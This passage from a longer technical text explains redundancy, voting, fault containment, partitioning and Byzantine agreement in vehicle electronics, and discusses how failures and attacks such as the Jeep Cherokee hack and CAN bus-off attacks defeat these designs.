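Replicas wear out, so *R* falls with time. At a constant failure rate *λ*, it reaches one half after about 0.69/*λ* hours. A triple that nobody repairs is much more reliable than one computer early on, but it becomes less reliable once *R* drops below one half, and its mean life is 5/(6*λ), shorter than the 1/*λ* of one computer. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, *R* would take about 69,000 hours to reach one half, several times a car's driving life, and a workshop can replace a failed replica long before that.

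The crossover is a more realistic concern for attacks. Suppose three different programs each have a separate flaw, and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of breaking each one. The chance of breaking at least two is then 65 per cent, so voting gives the attacker slightly better odds than a single program would.

A single voter also limits the reliability and security of the whole system. If the voter fails with probability 10⁻⁷ in an hour, the replicas' failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ hardly matters. An intruder who controls the voter can ignore the replicas. Designers therefore replicate the voter or move the vote into the actuator, for example by having each of several steering motors compare the commands it receives.

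### Voting on nearly equal values

Exact voting accepts only results that match bit for bit. It works when replicas run the same program on the same inputs in the same order, because any difference is then an error.

Replicas in a car often have separate sensors and clocks, so even healthy ones give slightly different answers. If the front wheels are turning at 20 degrees per second, two replicas that read the angle 10 ms apart will differ by 0.2 degrees. Different programs can disagree even on identical inputs, because computers round intermediate results and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Knight and Leveson report that such rounding differences made working programs look faulty in a trial that preceded their experiment, so they gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision.

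Approximate voting allows for these differences, for example by taking the median. If the replicas compute 2.00, 2.03 and 32 degrees, no two match exactly, but the median is 2.03. The average would be about 12, enough to send the car off the road. With one faulty replica out of three, the median always lies between the two healthy values or equals one of them.

Another method treats values as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, however, 2.0 and 2.8 both agree with 2.4 but not with each other. A tight tolerance causes false alarms, and a loose one lets real errors through. The A310's time delay eased this problem by ignoring brief differences.

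Neither method works well for decisions. If a planner brakes for obstacles nearer than 40 metres, replicas that measure 39.9 and 40.1 metres will choose different actions. If one replica plans a path to the left of a parked lorry and another plans a path to the right, the average path runs into the lorry. A common solution is for the replicas to agree on the inputs first and then run identical calculations, so that exact voting works again. Agreement is harder if a faulty sender can send different values to different replicas, and tolerating one such fault then usually takes four replicas.

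Approximate voting also gives an intruder some influence over the result. If the voter takes the median, one compromised replica can shift the result only within the range of the healthy values, so the bias is small when that range is small. Attacking a healthy replica may be easier. An intruder can delay the sensor messages to one replica, making that replica's results differ from the others until the system excludes it as faulty.

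### One cause, three failures

The formula for TMR assumes that replicas fail independently. Suppose each of three steering computers fails with probability *p* = 10⁻⁵ in an hour. Three pairs are possible, so the probability that at least two fail is about 3*p*² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is about thirty times lower than the ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ for random hardware failures.

The beta-factor model drops the assumption of full independence. It assigns a share *β* of each replica's failures to causes that strike all replicas together and treats the rest as independent:

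*P* ≈ 3[(1 − *β*)*p*]² + *βp*.

If *β* is 2 per cent, the independent part is still about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the common part is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the system misses its target by a factor of twenty. Going to five replicas would cut the independent part to about 10⁻¹⁴ but leave the common part unchanged. To meet the target, the designer would have to reduce *β* to 0.1 per cent or make each computer more reliable. Common-cause failures are too rare to count in a single product, so engineers usually estimate *β* from checklists on separation, diversity and testing, which are rather weak support for such an important number.

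An attacker may also have an exploit that works on every identical replica. One malicious message may be enough to reach them all, since replicas usually process the same inputs. The three outputs then match, and the voter passes on the attacker's command. If such an attack succeeds with probability *q* in an hour, it raises the system's failure probability by about *q*, whether the system has one replica, three or seven. For *q* = 10⁻⁶, the total becomes 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, most of it due to the attack.

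That value of *q* is only illustrative. Before anyone has found the flaw, *q* is practically zero, and once an exploit circulates it may approach one for every car within reach. Engineers can improve their estimate of *β* by collecting more years of field data, but this helps little in estimating *q*.

### Separating the replicas

To reduce *β*, designers remove what the replicas share. Separate power supplies stop one short circuit from disabling every replica. Separate wiring helps only if the cables take different routes, because a crash can sever two cables that run side by side. Different chips reduce the risk from a flaw in one manufacturer's design, and different software reduces the risk from programming mistakes. Some shared causes are hard to foresee. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant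 system.

Under ISO 26262, a designer who separates redundant parts may use ASIL decomposition, which replaces one ASIL D requirement with two redundant requirements rated C and A, B and B, or D and none. Each part must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone. The main attraction is cost, since two ASIL B computers may be cheaper to develop than one ASIL D computer. *Intrusion Resilience Systems for Modern Vehicles* (Shoker, Rahli and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes decomposition as a way to gain safety from cheap redundant computers.

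The standard permits the lower levels only if the parts are sufficiently independent. The designer has to show that no single cause can disable both parts and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Two copies of the same hardware or software generally do not meet this requirement. The numerical targets for random hardware failures stay at the original level. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes decomposition as placing the pieces of a program on different cores. Cores on one chip normally share a clock and a power supply, so the designer would still have to address both as possible shared causes of failure.

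This analysis concerns failures, so it may leave out links that an attacker could use. For example, two steering programs from different suppliers may run on different chips with separate power but accept updates from the same server, so anyone who controls that server can replace both programs.

### A duplicated computer in production

Tesla's 2019 driving computer, Hardware 3, duplicates the processor and its supporting components. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, one circuit board carries two complete processors of Tesla's own design. Each has its own power subsystem, working memory and flash storage, from which it boots its own copy of the operating system. The board has two independent power supplies, one for each chip. Half of the eight external cameras draw power from one supply and half from the other, but both chips receive video from all eight. In conference slides, the Tesla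 engineers Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues add that the cameras' fields of view overlap, so if one supply fails, the cameras on the other should still cover part of the lost view.

Each chip computes a plan for the car. A safety system with a dual-core lockstep processor compares the plans, and the car acts on them if they agree. WikiChip does not explain which plan the car follows if they differ, and comparing two plans cannot by itself show which one is wrong. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful* reports that Elon Musk said any part could fail and the car would keep driving. For that to be true, a failing chip must stop sending plans, or its fault must be detectable in some other way. Wan and colleagues describe the arrangement differently, with one copy as a backup in case the other has an error it cannot recover from.

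Duplicated hardware also needs software that uses it. Tesla began installing its HW3 computer in cars in March 2019. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3’s Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* reports that an owner who inspects Tesla's software found signs that the redundancy had become active only in update 19.40.50.1. TeslaMagz reports that Tesla claims its later AI4 computer also has two chips that check each other.

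The two processors in the 2019 computer have the same design and sit on the same board behind the glove compartment. The duplication therefore protects much better against a burnt-out chip or a lost power supply than against a design flaw or water on the board. A security system on each chip checks that the software carries Tesla's signature. This keeps out other programs, but Tesla's own software can still contain vulnerabilities.

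### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, *N* teams write separate programs from one specification, and a voter compares the results. The idea comes from hardware, where failures caused by physical wear can be expected to be independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this expectation does not automatically apply to software, because programs fail through design faults.

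Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a separate, thoroughly tested program.

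Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

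A shared education does not explain the result, because all the common faults examined involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 tests and one from California failed on 936. If these failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together on about two tests, but they did so on 325.

Some of the common mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. In a questionnaire,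 the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as difficult.

Voting would still have helped. The average program failed on about 702 tests in a million. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts of joint failures, two or more programs in an average group of three would have failed on about 37 in a million, making the group roughly 19 times better than a single program. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's reliability.

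Knight and Leveson drew a similarly limited conclusion. They advised against relying on N-version programming in life-critical systems until more evidence was available, but did not claim that it never works. The programs in their study had only 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes too. Supporters of the method objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

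Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently, given the reliability that life-critical systems need. If two programs each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour and their failures are independent, they would fail together on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years of operation.

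### Vulnerabilities shared between operating systems

For attacks, the equivalent question is how many vulnerabilities two different programs share. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied this using US National Vulnerability Database entries for 11 server operating systems from 1994 to 2011. After they removed entries that were disputed, duplicated or too vague, 2,270 vulnerabilities remained.

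They counted the shared ones for all 55 pairs of systems, both for complete installations and for a stripped-down server with no optional applications, which an attacker can reach only over the network. The table gives a selection.

| Pair | Vulnerabilities in each | Shared, complete installation | Shared, stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
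| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| OpenBSD and Windows Server 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

Systems from the same family share code and therefore flaws. Systems from different families had few vulnerabilities in common. Nine pairs shared none in complete installations, and 18 shared none in stripped-down ones. These counts come from the study's table; its text gives 11 and 21. Some of the zeros are weaker evidence because they involve Windows Server 2008, which existed for only the last four years of the period.

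The most widespread flaw, which affected six systems, was in the software for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. It allowed an attacker to block service but not to take control. A blocked steering computer is a serious matter in a moving car, although Garcia and colleagues find the flaw's limits reassuring because data stay confidential and intact.

The fraction of vulnerabilities that systems share plays much the same role for attacks as *β* does for accidental failures. In complete installations, Debian shared 31 per cent of its vulnerabilities with Red Hat, whereas OpenBSD shared only 1.3 per cent with Windows Server 2003. The comparison with *β* is loose because a database entry is not an attack and, as Garcia and colleagues point out, a shared vulnerability may need a separate exploit for each system. But an attacker can choose the few flaws that are shared, so even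 a small fraction may be enough to compromise both systems.

Diversity still makes an attack harder when the replicas have no exploitable flaws in common. A single unpublished vulnerability is enough to attack identical replicas, but if the replicas are fully diverse, the attacker needs a different one for each replica in the majority. The manufacturer may patch the first vulnerability before the attacker finds the second. That advantage depends on quick updates, and cars often get updates more slowly than servers do.

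### Changing the replicas while driving

In 2023, Li, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to combine diversity with replacement in connected vehicles, which they call dynamic heterogeneous redundancy. Three different "executors", each with its own hardware and software, perform the same function. An arbiter compares their outputs, and a controller can replace any of them from a pool of further executors. What happens next depends on the outputs:

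- If one executor differs from the other two, the controller replaces it.
- If the replacement also disagrees with the other two, those two may both be wrong, and the controller replaces one of them at random.
- If all three differ, a fresh executor from the pool takes over alone while the others undergo checks and repair.
- If all three agree, the controller still replaces one from time to time, in case all of them are wrong in the same way.

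In ordinary voting, two compromised replicas can outvote a healthy one indefinitely. Under these rules, they can do so only until the replacements expose them, but in the meantime the vehicle follows the wrong commands. When all three executors disagree, the vehicle depends on a single unchecked computer.

Li and colleagues simulated the scheme with a Markov model that treats both failures and attacks as random disturbances. With one disturbance every ten seconds, they report that the system functioned 99.97 per cent of the time, or about one second of interruption per hour. But when they compared different numbers of executors, three executors reached only 97.7 per cent with one disturbance a minute, or about 83 seconds of interruption per hour. Fewer disturbances should not give a worse result, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The model also depends on the probability that two executors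 fail in the same way. Li and colleagues take this to be generally below 10⁻⁴ for executors with different chips, operating systems and applications, citing Garcia and colleagues. That evidence comes from counts of published flaws in server software, which are a weak basis for estimating the probability in a car.

Li and colleagues also fitted a prototype to an automated minibus. Three driver-assistance systems served as the executors, one with radar and a camera, one with cameras and one with lidar. A fourth, camera-based system formed the pool. The arbiter compared their outputs every 100 ms in two five-minute tests. In the first test, they blocked the lidar system's messages while an obstacle stood on the road. The other two systems reported the obstacle and the bus drove around it, but with the lidar system alone, the bus hit the obstacle. In the second test, a laser made the lidar report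 a nonexistent obstacle. The complete system outvoted the lidar and the bus drove on, but with lidar alone it braked and stopped.

Li and colleagues call this a proof of concept and note that only one executor failed in each test. The baseline was also easy to beat, since a single system fails when its messages are blocked. In the laser test, the protection came from the different sensors. Three identical computers with the same three sensor sets would probably have rejected the false obstacle too, so the test is weak evidence for the value of diverse chips and software. After the controller had replaced the lidar system, all three active executors used cameras, so someone who then projected a false image onto the road could have deceived all of them at once. The arbiter was a single industrial computer running Ubuntu, with no replica.

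### What diversity costs

Wan and colleagues estimate that replicating hardware more than doubles chip area and energy use. They studied a slow automated vehicle with a 6 kWh battery. It uses 0.6 kW to move and 0.175 kW for its driving computer, and runs for 7.7 hours on a charge. A second computer of the same kind would cut the running time to about 6.3 hours, and a third to about 5.3.

Wan and colleagues suggest replicating only the parts that need it most. When they injected bit flips into an open-source driving program, errors in three late stages, which turn a planned path into commands, reached the final output in 20 to 80 per cent of cases. Each stage took less than 0.1 ms. Perception was far less sensitive but took more than 100 ms. It therefore makes sense to duplicate the short, sensitive calculations in hardware and to protect perception with less demanding software checks. This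 works for random bit flips, the only faults they consider. An attacker, however, could look for the rare corruption of perception that does reach the brakes.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that *N* diverse versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one. Each version also needs its own tests and security updates. If an update changes how one version treats a borderline case and the others don't get the same change until a week later, healthy replicas may start to disagree.

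Diversity can also come from cheaper sources. Shoker and colleagues propose buying ECUs and implementations of the AUTOSAR software standard from different suppliers, since several offer products that meet the same specifications. Diversity can also be generated automatically. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) run two copies of one program with different memory addresses, so an exploit that overwrites a particular address affects the copies differently and can be detected by comparing them. This method does not protect against flaws in the program's logic, such as a missing check on who sent a command, because both copies contain them.

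The Shape of Code reports that language models have recently made it easy to generate many programs from one specification, and that people have begun to experiment with this. These programs may not differ in their mistakes, however. Students at two universities made the same mistake of leaving out 180 degrees, and programs from a single model may have at least as much in common. It would be wise to repeat Knight and Leveson's count of joint failures before relying on a vote among such programs.

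Diversity can also make it easier for an attacker to stop a car. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one program during a year. With two identical replicas and a comparator, the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of sending false commands. With two different programs whose flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.01 per cent. However, the attacker has about a 2 per cent chance of breaking at least one program, which would cause a mismatch and stop the car. A third program would let the car drive on after one intrusion, but would require another computer and another set of updates.

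## Keeping a fault or an intruder inside one part of the vehicle

Voting protects a car only if the fault that breaks one replica leaves the others working. If a capacitor shorts out a power supply that feeds three steering computers, all three stop, and the voter has nothing left to compare. Designers therefore divide the vehicle's electronics into fault-containment units and put barriers between them. They built most of these barriers to contain accidental faults, but some also hold back intruders.

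### Where one unit ends and the next begins

In *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Kopetz (2004) defines a fault-containment region as a set of subsystems that share a resource that a single fault can affect, and assumes that each region fails independently of the others. A designer can find the boundaries by listing what each pair of computers shares. If one fault could disable both computers, the designer puts the two in the same region.

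Two steering computers with separate processors still form one unit if they share a power supply, a clock oscillator or a memory chip. Two programs on one processor also form one unit, because a crash of the shared operating system stops both. Location matters too, since water that leaks into a box can ruin every computer inside it.

Shared resources are easy to overlook. Koopman (2014), in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure*, cites a Siemens study of an electronic throttle with two redundant electrical signals. A single converter digitized both signals for the processor, so one fault in it could corrupt both. The study identified this as a critical flaw.

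Kopetz treats a whole chip as one unit, however many cores it has, because its parts share the same space, silicon, manufacturing process, power supply and clock. He therefore rejects the assumption that an error detector can be independent of other circuits on the same chip. This conflicts with lockstep, which normally puts both cores and the comparator on one chip. *The Transient Tolerant Time-Triggered System-on-Chip (4TSoC)*, a thesis from Kopetz's university, argues instead for containment mechanisms within a chip, partly because integration reduces costs. Some of the disagreement comes from Kopetz's target of at most one system failure in 10⁹ hours, using components that fail a thousand times as often. If one component fault in a thousand also disabled the detector and caused a system failure, those failures alone would reach the limit.

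Full independence is expensive because it generally requires separate power supplies and physical and electrical isolation, according to *Bus Architectures For Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 2001). Usually only aircraft makers provide these, and carmakers often accept small compromises. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, written by a researcher at a supplier of safety architectures, adds that carmakers tend to divide the electronics by function first and fit containment units in afterwards.

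Rushby counts only physical faults, such as damage, ageing and cosmic rays, and requires certification to rule out design faults. An intruder usually gets in through a design fault, so the boundaries that contain an attack can differ from those that contain a physical fault. Two ECUs at opposite ends of the car are separate units for a short circuit, but they are effectively one unit for an intruder if they accept the same diagnostic password. Conversely, a burnt-out chip stops every program on it, but an intruder in one program may be unable to reach another if the two are well separated.

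### A contained fault can still send wrong messages

A fault can stay inside one unit while the error it causes spreads to others. Suppose a steering computer's memory fails without damaging any other computer, but the steering computer then sends the motor controller an angle of 32 degrees instead of 2. A fault-free motor controller that follows this message also acts wrongly, so the two units no longer fail independently. Kopetz concludes that the error detector must belong to a different unit from the computer it checks, because one fault could otherwise disable both.

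He also distinguishes errors in time from errors in value. A device that contains only the transmission schedule can block a message sent at the wrong moment. To recognise a wrong steering angle, a device needs something to compare it with, such as a second calculation or a physical limit. Network barriers mainly check timing and who may send what, so they offer little protection against an intruder who sends false values from the right computer at the right time.

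### Memory protection and partitions

The innermost barrier separates programs on one processor. A memory protection unit stores the address ranges that each program may read or write, checks every access, and interrupts a program that goes outside its ranges. Engineers introduced this protection to contain programming mistakes, such as a media player writing past the end of its buffer, which would otherwise overwrite the target steering angle.

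An intruder who has taken over the media player faces the same check. But the operating system's kernel sets the permitted ranges, so an intruder who controls the kernel can change them. Network and graphics chips may also write to memory without going through the processor, so they need their own check. An intruder can also bypass the barrier by accessing memory rows rapidly enough to flip bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to other programs.

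A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating systems. It divides a computer into partitions, each with its own memory and often its own operating system. It can also divide processor time. For example, it might give braking 2 ms and the displays 5 ms in every 10 ms. When the displays' time is up, the hypervisor interrupts them, so neither an endless loop nor malware in the display partition can delay the brakes by taking extra time.

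On a multicore chip, partitions may run simultaneously on cores that share a cache and a connection to memory. A display program that moves a lot of data can then slow the braking program. If the braking calculation normally takes 1.8 ms and must finish within 2 ms, a 15 per cent slowdown makes it miss its deadline. An attacker could cause such a delay without reading or writing any forbidden address.

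Rushby describes partitioning as the problem of giving shared computers the barriers that separate computers have naturally. Aircraft makers faced this problem before carmakers did, and their standard ARINC 653 defines a common interface for partitioned systems. Rapita Systems, which makes verification tools, quotes a specification's warning against treating ARINC 653 compliance as proof of robust partitioning. The designer still has to show that the particular hardware and hypervisor keep the partitions separate.

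Part of that proof can serve both safety and security. For a NASA report, DiVito (1998) built a formal model of partitioning using mathematical techniques from computer security. Simplicity also helps both. Kopetz sketches a computer whose two safety-critical partitions depend on only one small, fixed connector unit, which leaves engineers less to verify and attackers less to search for flaws. A flaw in a full hypervisor, by contrast, can expose every partition on the computer.

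### Gateways and the Jeep Cherokee

A gateway is a computer that joins two or more networks and forwards only permitted messages. If a short circuit blocks the network for doors and windows, the gateway keeps the braking network running. It also stops an intruder in a door controller from sending brake commands, as long as the gateway's rules don't let those commands through.

Some messages have to cross between networks. If the gateway lets the entertainment system choose a driving mode, for example, an intruder in that system can choose one too. Shoker and colleagues point out that network security tools have no information about the applications, so they cannot detect an intrusion at that level or stop it from spreading to other ECUs. The gateway also runs its own software, and an intruder who controls it can reach every network it connects.

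The diagnostic port also needs a boundary because anyone in the car can plug a device into it. *Security Issues in Controller Area Networks in Automobiles* (2017) reports that some manufacturers, such as BMW, gave the port a separate sub-network, while others connected it directly to the CAN bus.

The 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack is the best-known case of a missing boundary. *CANShield* (2022) recounts that the security researchers Miller and Valasek compromised a Jeep remotely and sent malicious CAN messages that made it malfunction on a highway. The Jeep's entertainment unit was connected to both a mobile network and the vehicle's control networks. The unit's main processor could not send CAN messages itself, but it could replace the software on a second chip that could. The second chip did not check whether the new software was genuine, so separating the two chips offered little protection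 against an intruder.

Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to *An Overview of Attacks and Defences on Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Dibaei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019). Owners could install a software update from a USB stick, and the mobile operator blocked the route through its network. These measures closed the known way in but left the wiring unchanged. An intruder who found another flaw in the entertainment unit would still have been only one chip away from the control networks.

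### Time-triggered schedules and bus guardians

A gateway cannot protect computers on the same network from each other. On CAN, a computer may transmit whenever it has a message and the bus is free. A faulty computer can therefore transmit constantly and block the others, a failure engineers call a "babbling idiot".

In a time-triggered network, designers decide in advance when each computer may transmit. The steering computer might have the first 0.2 ms of every 5 ms round, the brake computer the next 0.2 ms, and so on. The computers synchronize their clocks by comparing them and correcting towards an average that ignores outliers. Receivers identify a sender by the time of its message, so messages don't need addresses. If a computer stops sending, the others can detect its empty slot within one round.

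A faulty computer may transmit outside its scheduled slots, so designers add a bus guardian. This separate device has its own clock and copy of the schedule, and it connects the computer to the network only during that computer's slots. In the Boeing 777's SAFEbus, network interfaces are paired, and each controls its partner's access to the bus. In 2001, Rushby put the cost at typically a few hundred dollars per computer, which is high for a car.

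Kopetz and colleagues in Vienna developed a cheaper network, the Time-Triggered Architecture, for both cars and aircraft. Its early guardians shared a power supply with the network controllers they guarded and relied on them for a start signal. A later design made the guardians independent by moving them into two central hubs in separate places. This layout also withstands local damage better. A crash that crushes one computer can cut every cable of a shared bus at that point, but the hubs can stay connected to the other computers.

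Fault-injection experiments show how much a guardian's independence matters. Kopetz compares how often faulty computers fell silent with how often they failed in some other way, such as by sending at the wrong time. There were about 50 silent failures for each non-silent one without a detector for timing errors, and about 1,000 with a local guardian. With a central guardian, the experimenters had observed only silent failures.

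Kopetz assumes that a computer may suffer one silent transient failure in 1,000 hours. At that rate, the ratios imply one disruptive failure in about 50,000 hours without a guardian and one in about a million hours with a local guardian. Even with the guardian, the rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is a hundred times the ASIL D target, although many of these failures would not endanger anyone. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the underlying failure rate comes from a time when chips were different.

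A guardian also keeps an intruder from flooding the bus or sending in another computer's slot, as long as the intruder cannot change the guardian's schedule. But it does not block a false steering angle sent in the steering computer's own slot.

Kopetz assumes that a channel and its guardian may lose messages but can never create them. This is plausible for a broken central hub, but Rushby notes that the hub is basically a modified network controller. If an intruder can reprogram it, it may well create messages. Authentication codes would expose forged messages, but the hub could still discard genuine ones.

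Ethernet switches can do part of a guardian's work in newer cars. Dibaei and colleagues point out that a switch can stop a hijacked ECU from flooding the network with data.

### CAN's error counters

CAN has no guardian, but each CAN controller can disconnect its own computer from the bus. A sender compares every bit it transmits with the bit it reads back from the bus, and receivers check the checksum and format. A controller that detects an error normally sends an error flag of six consecutive 0 bits. A 0 overrides a 1 on CAN, so the flag corrupts the message for every computer on the bus. The receivers discard the message and the sender transmits it again.

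This works well against occasional noise. But a computer with a defective receiver might find errors in every message and spoil them all. To limit such damage, each controller has a transmit counter and a receive counter. The transmit counter rises by 8 after a failed transmission and falls by 1 after a successful one. The receive counter usually rises by 1 when the controller detects an error in someone else's message and falls by 1 when a message arrives intact. The counters determine what the computer may do:

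| State | Counters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error-active | both at most 127 | takes part normally and can spoil faulty messages |
| Error-passive | either above 127 | can still send, but its error flags consist of 1s and do not disturb other senders |
| Bus-off | transmit counter above 255 | disconnected |

From zero, 16 failed transmissions in a row bring the transmit counter to 128, and 32 bring it to 256. If a fraction *f* of transmissions fails, the counter tends to rise when

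8*f* > 1 − *f*, that is, when *f* > 1/9.

A loose connector that corrupts one message in twenty will therefore rarely cause a disconnection. If it corrupts one in five, the counter rises by 0.8 per message on average, and the computer disconnects after about 320 messages.

A disconnected computer may rejoin the bus after its controller has detected 128 sequences of 11 consecutive 1 bits, the pattern on a quiet bus. These 1,408 bits take at least 2.8 ms at 500 kbit/s.

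This scheme is weak because the counters are in the same unit as the fault they are supposed to contain, and a defective controller may not follow the rules. The counters also register only faulty transmissions, so a computer's transmit counter can stay at zero even if it floods the bus with correctly formed messages or sends one that contains a wrong angle.

### Disconnecting a healthy computer or a malicious one

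The transmit counter records failed transmissions, whatever their cause. An intruder who controls one computer can therefore disrupt a healthy computer's transmissions until that computer disconnects itself. Cho and Shin (2016), in *Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable*, demonstrated this "bus-off attack" on a prototype network and two real vehicles. Authentication codes don't prevent it, because the attacker only has to block genuine messages. The attack also resembles an ordinary fault, which can mislead intrusion detectors.

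Cho and Shin report that most vehicles respond to a disconnection with a "limp home" mode, which warns the driver and may, for example, limit engine speed. An intruder could disconnect a self-driving car's steering computer, then try to disconnect its replicas if they use the same bus. A fault-tolerance system that treats each disconnection as a random failure would greatly underestimate the chance of a second one.

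Choosing how quickly a disconnected computer should rejoin the bus involves a trade-off. Rushby cites an estimate that steer-by-wire can tolerate an interruption of at most 50 ms, which is a reason to reconnect computers automatically. But a computer with a real defect would then disturb the bus again. Cho and Shin cite a recommendation that a person intervene, or that the whole system shut down in a controlled way, because a disconnection usually indicates a serious error. Under that policy, one successful attack can disable a healthy computer for the rest of the trip.

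The problem has lasted because it follows from the CAN standard. CAN in Automation, an association of CAN manufacturers and users, conceded that a similar attack by researchers at the Politecnico di Milano successfully denied service. Serag, Bhatia and colleagues (2021) later found three more weaknesses in the standard's error handling. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) still lists bus-off among the main denial-of-service attacks on CAN.

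The same mechanism can remove an intruder. In *Controller Area Network Intrusion Prevention System Leveraging Fault Recovery*, Olufowobi, Hounsinou and Bloom (2019) added a detector that checks message timing. If wheel-speed messages normally arrive every 10 ms and an extra one arrives after 3 ms, the detector sends an error frame before the message is complete. The receivers discard the message, and the sender's transmit counter rises by 8. If the forged messages continue, the malicious computer disconnects and restarts, which clears any malware stored only in its working memory.

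In a published log, the targeted computer became error-passive 2.7 ms after the first error and disconnected about 7 ms after that error. About 5 ms after disconnecting, its counters were back at zero and it could send again. Disconnection alone therefore gives little protection, and the defence depends on restarting the computer. Olufowobi and colleagues acknowledge that computers with remote connections typically don't restart after a disconnection, so manufacturers would have to add this feature.

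The detector needs little hardware. With its timing check, it made the smallest CAN controller 14 to 19 per cent larger, depending on the method and the type of circuit counted. However, a restart does not remove malware from permanent storage or repair the flaw that let the intruder in. The method also depends on a trustworthy CAN controller, because a reprogrammed one could ignore its counters. A forger who silences the genuine sender and copies its message timing would pass the timing check. False alarms could disconnect healthy computers, so Olufowobi and colleagues restrict the restarts to computers that don't control safety-critical functions.

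### Whether central computers weaken containment

Spreading a vehicle's functions across dozens of separate ECUs limits the damage from a burnt-out chip. But if the ECUs share a CAN bus, an intruder in any one of them can forge messages, flood the bus or cause disconnections. Moving the functions into a few central computers may therefore improve protection against attacks, even if it makes hardware faults more damaging.

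Dibaei and colleagues write that a central computer with access to every sensor can combine all their data and may make better decisions. Centralising also has security benefits, because engineers have fewer computers to update and defend, and powerful processors can run memory protection, hypervisors and cryptography that small controllers often cannot. Ethernet switches can also restrict which computers communicate.

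Shoker and colleagues nevertheless advise against a fully centralised design on security grounds, because such a design creates a single point of failure and attack. Kopetz's rule about chips also supports this advice for hardware faults. If steering, braking and perception share one chip, a single physical fault can stop all three, and no hypervisor can prevent that.

Research from 2026 gives each side some support. Wang and colleagues' tests showed that an unchecked kernel can leave nearly every program with too little error detection, but that small checker cores can check the kernel with moderate overhead. Most of the attacks that Breier and Hou examined involved test and service functions. With fewer computers, engineers have fewer such functions to secure, but each one may give access to more of the car. Neither study compared a centralised car with a distributed one, so neither settles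 the dispute.

Two or three central computers can contain a hardware fault, such as a burnt-out chip, about as well as many small ECUs, provided that each has its own power, clock and network connections and can take over the essential functions. Shoker and colleagues suggest a compromise of this kind, in which a cluster of computers replaces the single central controller. Intruders are harder to contain this way, because if every computer in the cluster runs the same hypervisor, a single exploitable hypervisor flaw may give an intruder access to all of them.

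## Agreement between computers when some may send false messages

A faulty computer can send 2 degrees to one steering replica and 32 degrees to another, even if it damages nothing outside its own fault-containment unit. Replicas that vote on exact results need identical inputs, so they must first agree on what the sender sent. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared this to generals who surround a city and must agree on one plan by messenger, although some are traitors. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component may do anything, including sending different values to different receivers.

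### Why three computers cannot agree

Suppose computer A reads the steering angle and sends it to computers B and C, and any one of the three may be faulty. A useful procedure must ensure that B and C use the same value if both are healthy, and that every healthy receiver uses the value A sent if A is healthy.

B and C can check on A by telling each other what they received. But B may then be in either of these situations:

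- A is healthy and sends 2 degrees to both. C is faulty and reports to B that it received 32.
- A is faulty and sends 2 degrees to B and 32 to C. C is healthy and correctly reports 32.

B receives the same messages in both cases, 2 degrees from A and 32 degrees from C, so it must act the same way in both. It has to use 2 degrees in the first case, because A is healthy, so it also uses 2 degrees in the second. By the same argument, C has to use the 32 degrees it received from A, so the two healthy computers use different angles in the second case. Further messages don't help, because the faulty computer can keep its reports consistent with both cases.

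Lamport and colleagues showed that three computers cannot guarantee even approximate agreement, where B and C end up within a fixed tolerance of each other and, if A is healthy, of A's value.

### Four computers for one fault

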